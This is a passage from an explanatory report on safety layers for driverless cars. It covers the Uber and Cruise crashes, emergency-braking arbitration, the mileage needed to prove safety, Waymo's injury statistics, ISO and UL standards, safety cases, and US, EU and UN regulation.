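This suggests braking gently while the layer confirms the hazard. If the stopped van is real, braking at 3 m/s² for half a second and then fully at 6 m/s² stops the vehicle in 22.3 m, compared with 18.75 m for full braking from the start, so the layer would have to act 3.6 m earlier. Waiting half a second without braking would add 7.5 m to the stopping distance.

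Public records show that automated cars are often hit from behind, but not how often needless braking is the cause. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Some of the drivers who hit the test cars may have been inattentive.

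A later recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), is a clearer example of the problem. It covers 1,194 vehicles from the robotaxi company Cruise. The software could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which is when braking is most likely to cause a crash.

### Delayed braking in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

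| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 19.9 to 19.6 m/s | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
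| 0 s | 17.4 m/s | Impact |

Uber's engineers had added the pause because they worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. It applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. But the software gave no alert when the pause began, and the operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show.

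After the pause, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Without the pause, the car would probably still have hit, but at a lower speed. It was about 22 m away when the pause began and was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. Under Uber's limits at the time, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 17.4 to about 13.6 m/s. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 9.7 m/s, with less than a third of the energy of the actual impact. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

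The system had a larger opportunity to avoid the crash earlier, since its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision.

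The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. When Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's movements, the system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three.

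Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research in Britain restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions had increased the risk.

Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s) on a one-mile loop, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms on the 45 mph road where the crash happened.

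### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 8.3 m/s. It ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s.

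Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that its software was designed to choose a response after every collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The choice was wrong in this case. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed why, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator. Just before the impact, the lidar could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal classification would have triggered an emergency stop, but the side classification triggered a search for a stopping place in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane but moved anyway because its map mislabeled the lane's edge.

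A check for faults in the car's own motion ended the dragging. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the software slowed the car to a stop. It never recognized the person under the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m. Cruise's remote staff connected when the car was already moving, too late to prevent the manoeuvre. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still.

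Exponent says the collision with her may have been unavoidable, but Koopman, using figures from Exponent's report, argues that the car could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 6.6 m ahead, and the car was travelling at 8.2 m/s. With braking of 8 m/s², it needed 4.2 m to stop, which left 0.28 s for the system to respond. With 6 m/s², the system had 0.11 s. Whether the car could have stopped in time therefore depends heavily on how quickly it could start braking and how hard it could brake.

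### Choosing a fallback

The industry calls the state a car should reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and other actions may carry less risk. Cruise's pull-over would have been reasonable after a scraped door on a busy street, but with a person under the car, any movement was dangerous.

Cruise's software acted on a single classification of the crash, although the evidence for it was poor. A better rule would weigh the harm from each mistake. If dragging a person is 10,000 times worse than blocking a city lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever the probability that someone is underneath is above one in 10,000. After an impact with a pedestrian nearby, that probability is much higher. The car could stay stopped until a remote operator had looked at the camera images.

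Staying still can also be the wrong choice. Drivers on a motorway may not expect a stationary car in their lane, and a car that stops on a railway crossing has to move before the next train. The Zoox robotaxi that stopped inside an active fire scene had to reverse out.

The neuro-symbolic guard has a related weakness. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the rules permitted no way forward and the guard stopped the car. The simulator recorded this as a timeout, which is better than a collision. But on a real road, a car stopped partly in the oncoming lane could cause a head-on crash.

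Whether even simple braking is safe depends on where the car is. Mosaic's emergency stop is a straight-line deceleration that does not have to pass verification. Braking at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s, the car travels 14 m before it stops. On a bend with a radius of 60 m, a straight stop would carry it about 1.6 m towards the outside of the curve, which could put it partly in the next lane. A fallback that follows the lane would avoid this, but it needs a working estimate of where the lane is.

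### Who may disable the safety layer?

In the Tempe crash, Uber's test car was a Volvo whose factory safety systems switched off automatically in self-driving mode. Uber had designed the car this way and Volvo had made it possible, so nobody had tampered with the brakes. There were real technical reasons for the design, but Uber was able to resolve them after the crash by changing its radar frequencies, and it then kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

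The driving software should not be able to switch off the layer that checks it, since a fault in the software could then remove the protection against that fault. Engineers sometimes need to switch the layer off, for example to test a new sensor. They could require a second team to approve this, and prevent the car from driving itself until a replacement layer has passed the same tests as the original. The car should also record every period in which the layer was off.

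The same controls should apply to delays and thresholds. Uber's one-second pause left emergency braking installed but made it useless for any hazard the software recognized in the last second before a collision. Raising a threshold to make the ride smoother could have a similar effect without appearing to disable anything.

### Two controllers and one set of brakes

If two systems can operate the brakes, the car needs a rule for conflicting commands. The simplest rule is to apply whichever command brakes harder. Neither system can then cancel the other's emergency stop, and the car still brakes for a hazard that only one of them detects. But it also brakes for either system's false alarms.

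The rule does not work for steering, because steering left is not a stronger version of steering right. Braking and steering also share the tyres' limited grip, so a second system that commands full braking during a swerve could make the car slide into the obstacle it was avoiding.

Mosaic prevents such conflicts by giving one program the final choice. The car follows a verified trajectory if there is one and otherwise makes an emergency stop, so it never mixes steering from one plan with braking from another. But a fault in this program affects every plan. For Uber's cars, Uber and Volvo agreed on a priority that depends on the circumstances. This is more flexible, but engineers have to test each circumstance and the switches between them.

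Commands to start moving need a separate rule. If either controller reports that someone may be under or against the car, its command to hold the brakes should outrank any command to pull over. Releasing the brakes should require stronger evidence than applying them, just as Neural Simplex sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away.

### What fleets would have to measure

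Crash reports are not enough to determine how cautious a safety layer should be. NHTSA investigated Cruise's driving around pedestrians after two reports of crashes, and also found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Such reports do not show how often the cars braked unnecessarily or how many crashes an override prevented.

Companies could measure the harm from false interventions fairly quickly. For every override, the car would record its speed, how hard it braked, the distance to the vehicle behind and whether a collision followed. The fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in the example above would produce 3,600 false interventions a day. If one in 1,000 led to a collision, the company would have more than 100 collisions to study within a month.

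The benefit of overrides takes longer to measure. If the driving software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would need more than three months to collect 100 of them. Engineers could find out which overrides were necessary by replaying each one in simulation without the intervention and checking whether the car would have hit anything. The simulation would have to predict what other people would have done, so engineers should report the doubtful cases separately.

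Companies could also install the override layer in human-driven cars, without letting it control the brakes, and count how often it would have braked. This would safely estimate false alarms before launch, but it cannot show how drivers behind would react to the braking. To include those effects, a company could randomly assign one of two acceptable braking thresholds to each of a group of similar cars and compare all injuries, including those to people in other vehicles.

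The records should continue after the car stops and show how long it stood in a traffic lane, whether anything hit it, whether it moved after touching a person and how soon a remote operator saw the scene. They should also include the hours in which the safety layer was disabled or its braking delayed, because a low rate of false interventions means little if the layer was often off.

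## What evidence is enough to put such a vehicle on the road?

A company has to decide whether to release a driverless car before it has most of the crash and override data that a fleet would supply. It can use three kinds of evidence: miles driven on public roads, engineering standards, and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use.

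### How many miles without a death?

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do better. If a car's true rate is F deaths per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a car that is only as safe as human drivers must have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

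n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Showing with 95% confidence that a rare event happens fewer than F times per mile takes roughly 3/F miles without one, since ln(0.05) is about −3. If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

Each death during the test raises the requirement. The table extends the calculation using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

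| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

A car whose true fatality rate is 80% below the human rate still has a 45% chance of causing at least one death over 275 million miles, and so of failing the 275-million-mile test.

Small improvements take far longer to show. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car whose fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. This matters little at 11 billion miles, where the car would be involved in about 100 deaths. But for a car whose fatality rate is 80% lower, the same formula gives 177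 million miles, fewer than even a car with no deaths would need to show that it is safer than human drivers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports a total of over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week and probably passed 275 million in early July.

That does not mean Waymo has passed the test. The company does not report fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It can compare injuries, which are much more common. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

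| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

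Three serious crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably at least 85%. The count could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. For all injuries, the human figure includes an upward correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The figures for human drivers also include drunk drivers and old cars, but the advantage remains under a stricter comparison. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

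Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The published totals do not show how often the Waymo car was struck rather than striking someone else, or how often it had braked unnecessarily.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about safety on freeways, from which California has barred Waymo's driverless cars. It also does not count cars that drive into a closed lane without hitting anything. The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's combination of parts works on city streets, but not that any one part is responsible.

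### What a software update does to the mileage

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. The combined total is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release, because Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes a constant failure rate.

Suppose a company replaces its driving software every eight weeks and its fleet covers 4 million miles a week, so each release drives 32 million miles. If nobody dies, the 95% upper confidence limit on that release's fatality rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the rate for human drivers in 2013.

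Injury data provide faster feedback. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower. The fleet would cover that distance in less than four weeks. But combining results from all releases could obscure a bad one. If an update made serious-injury crashes ten times as frequent for two weeks, it would cause about one additional crash on average, and Waymo's overall reduction in these crashes would fall only from 95% to 93%.

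Developers know more about a new release than how far it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence a developer can already justify. Suppose design reviews and simulation justify 90% confidence that a car has a tenth of the human fatality rate, and leave a 10% chance that it has double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises the 90% to almost 99%. If the initial confidence were 50%, the same miles would raise it only to 89%. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence, so the evidence behind it has to be good.

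A safety layer that stays the same when the driving software changes could reduce retesting. If the layer prevents 99% of the software's potentially fatal mistakes, the software can be allowed to make them 100 times as often as the vehicle is allowed to cause deaths. Engineers could show that the software meets that limit with 2.75 million miles of driving instead of 275 million, counting its mistakes from the safety layer's vetoes and from replayed recordings.

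The 99% figure is the weak point, because it depends on which mistakes the driver makes. Suppose the old driver makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a given distance and the layer catches 99. A retrained driver makes only 50 over the same distance, but the layer misses two of them. The vehicle is now twice as dangerous, even though the driver has improved and the layer has not changed. A Simplex proof still holds after retraining, but only for the hazards it covers, so the company would still have to test the new driver and the old layer together. There seems to be no public measurement of how much testing a stable layer saves.

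### Splitting a strict requirement

Engineering standards cover how a company designs and checks a vehicle, so they apply before its first mile on the road. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, called exposure (up to 4), and for how hard the harm is for people to avoid (up to 3). The standard's lookup table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and a hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

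Failing to brake for the stopped van would plausibly get the highest rating on all three scales, since a driverless car has nobody to step in. The requirement to brake would then be ASIL D. At that level, ISO 26262 calls for engineers to trace requirements into the code and test its branches thoroughly. This is demanding even for a conventional braking program, and it makes little sense for a neural network because the network's behaviour comes from its weights, not from branches in its code.

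The standard lets engineers divide such a requirement between two redundant parts:

| Original level | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

For a learned driver, the attractive option is to split the requirement into D and QM. A small conventional checker must meet the full ASIL D requirement, and the network it checks needs only ordinary quality management for this hazard. The company can then concentrate its strictest methods on the checker's few thousand lines of code.

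ISO 26262 requires that each part be able to satisfy the original requirement alone and that the parts be sufficiently independent. A checker that reads the learned detector's object list fails both conditions, because it cannot brake for a van that is missing from the list. In that design the detector remains part of the ASIL D function, so the company must still justify a neural network at the strictest level. The checker needs its own way to detect obstacles, such as the lidar geometry described earlier.

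The division also works only for failures to brake. If the car always applies the harder of the two braking commands, neither part can cancel the other's false alarm, so the checker and the network must each meet the full requirement not to brake needlessly.

### Standards for learned components

A network can run exactly as built, on a computer without faults, and still miss a van. ISO 26262 does not treat this as a malfunction, but ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases and calls them functional insufficiencies. For example, a detector that is bad at recognizing overturned lorries has an insufficiency, and an overturned lorry on the road is the condition that triggers it.

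Under ISO 21448, developers identify hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from them by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain, and then search for scenarios they missed. They need an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk may remain, and a validation target, which defines the evidence needed to show that the criterion is met. For example, if the criterion is at most one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours, the target could be 30,000 hours without one, by the same 3/F rule.

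ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before a full standard exists.) Developers have to derive the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and manage the training and test data, from deciding what the data must contain to checking the labels. They must also argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring the network after release.

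UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition by 2023, applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case that must cover the training data, the limits of the network and the effects of later changes, among many other topics. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe an architecture. A company could in principle satisfy it with an end-to-end model and no separate checker, but would need another convincing argument that the model's mistakes are rare enough.

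### Building a safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is that the service poses no "unreasonable risk", and the supporting claims address hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. The paper explains the method but does not present the safety case itself.

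For a Simplex controller, one branch of such a case might look like this:

- Claim: the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle, whatever the learned driver commands.
- The checker measures the distance to within an allowed error. The evidence would be tests with different vehicles, weather and obstructions.
- The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². The evidence would be brake tests, plus a rule that keeps the car off icy roads.
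- Every check finishes on time, even when the driving software is overloaded.
- No single fault disables both the driver and the checker.

Engineers can use the safety argument to see which of these supports is weak, which they could not learn from miles driven alone. They can also use it to identify what they must recheck after a change. A new network leaves the brake tests valid, but it may need more computing time, so engineers must recheck whether the system meets its deadlines.

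### How Zoox adds up risk

The framework that Zoox published in 2026 turns a safety case into a calculation. Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive per collision, per injury and per death, and combines the risks from driving behaviour, the vehicle itself and operations, including mistakes by remote staff. Miles per event cannot simply be added, but their inverses can:

1/M_total = 1/M_driving + 1/M_vehicle + 1/M_operations

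With invented figures of 2 million, 20 million and 10 million miles per injury, the total is about 1.5 million miles per injury.

To estimate the risk from driving, Zoox simulates many scenarios and weights the results by how often its fleet encounters each one. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 1,000 miles and the simulated car injures someone in one of every 100,000 variations, that scenario adds one injury per 100 million miles to the estimate. Very rare situations barely affect the estimate, so Zoox also tests a separate set of them, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a normal human driver.

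A new release must meet Zoox's targets before it may drive without a person. The targets are meant to make the car "significantly safer" than human drivers on the same kinds of roads. In its account, Zoox gives no figures for them and does not say how much of the result comes from its independent collision checker.

Zoox relies on analysis partly because its robotaxi has no steering wheel for a test driver to use. Zoox vice president Qi Hommes told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving now give the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That confidence is plausible for collisions and minor injuries. For deaths, 3 million miles without a fatality would show only that the rate is below about 100 per 100 million miles, a limit over 90 times the human rate in 2013. Zoox's fatality estimate therefore depends almost entirely on its simulations and assumptions.

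### What regulators require

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the UN forum mostly let the manufacturer choose the vehicle's architecture. Their rules do not require a conventional planner, a learned planner or a separate safety layer.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard yet covers how well an automated car must drive. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). US law requires such standards to be objective and testable, which could push NHTSA towards specific tests. In the meantime, it relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and grants exemptions for vehicles without manual controls. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes of automated vehicles between mid-June and the end of 2025.

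The agency can also press companies on particular failures. In a July 2026 letter, it warned developers about cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that by using this term, the agency rejects the idea that the problem is a rare edge case. The agency demanded better behaviour around flashing lights and cones but did not specify which component should provide it.

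In the European Union, an authority must approve the vehicle type before sale. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires evidence about the vehicle's behaviour and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. It gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable risk. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a vehicle meets this rate through road testing alone would take about 750 million miles without a death.

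Mobileye has passed part of this process. According to a company post from May 2026, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system in March, after a year-long review, for a report of conformity with the EU regulation. The post's headline, "TÜV SÜD Certifies Mobileye's AV Safety Approach for SAE Level 4", is stronger than its text. The reviewers examined processes, policies and who is responsible for what. They did not certify that a Mobileye car drives safely, or that its safety formulas use the right braking values.

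The UN rules adopted in June 2026 come in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which no country has to apply until its own regulators write it into national law. The United States and China both voted for it. The other, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognize each other's approvals. It was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July, and it becomes law for the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. China does not belong to the agreement behind Regulation 185.

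Both versions set the goal that an automated vehicle drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. They also require credible test methods and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. Because the rules rely more on the safety case than on pass/fail tests, authorities have to judge whether its argument is good.

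### Who checks the argument?

The company that writes a safety case wants to sell the vehicle, and it usually chooses the acceptance criteria, the tests and which results to publish. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because their writers look for evidence that the system is safe. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern and give it as a reason for publishing Waymo's method in advance. Publishing the method helps outsiders criticize it, but they cannot tell from the method whether Waymo overlooked an unfavourable test.

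A safety case can miss a serious hazard, as one did for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006, the year after the safety case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the fire hazard, which a careful analysis should have found.

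An independent assessor can reduce this problem if they have access to the raw results and may look for counterexamples. The US government proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, that would have required an independent assessment of each participant's safety case, according to PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. Basenor's *Trump Admin Orders NHTSA to Fast-Track National AV Rules* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the regulator withdrew it in June 2026. The regulator's July summary of its work on automated vehicles does not mention the programme.

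Companies could also state in advance what evidence would prove their safety claims wrong. In its safety case, a company might claim that its cars enter closed lanes less than once in 10,000 closures, and bind itself to restrict driving as soon as the data contradict this. An outside assessor could then check the count without having to understand the neural network, and the company could not redefine the claim after the first few failures.
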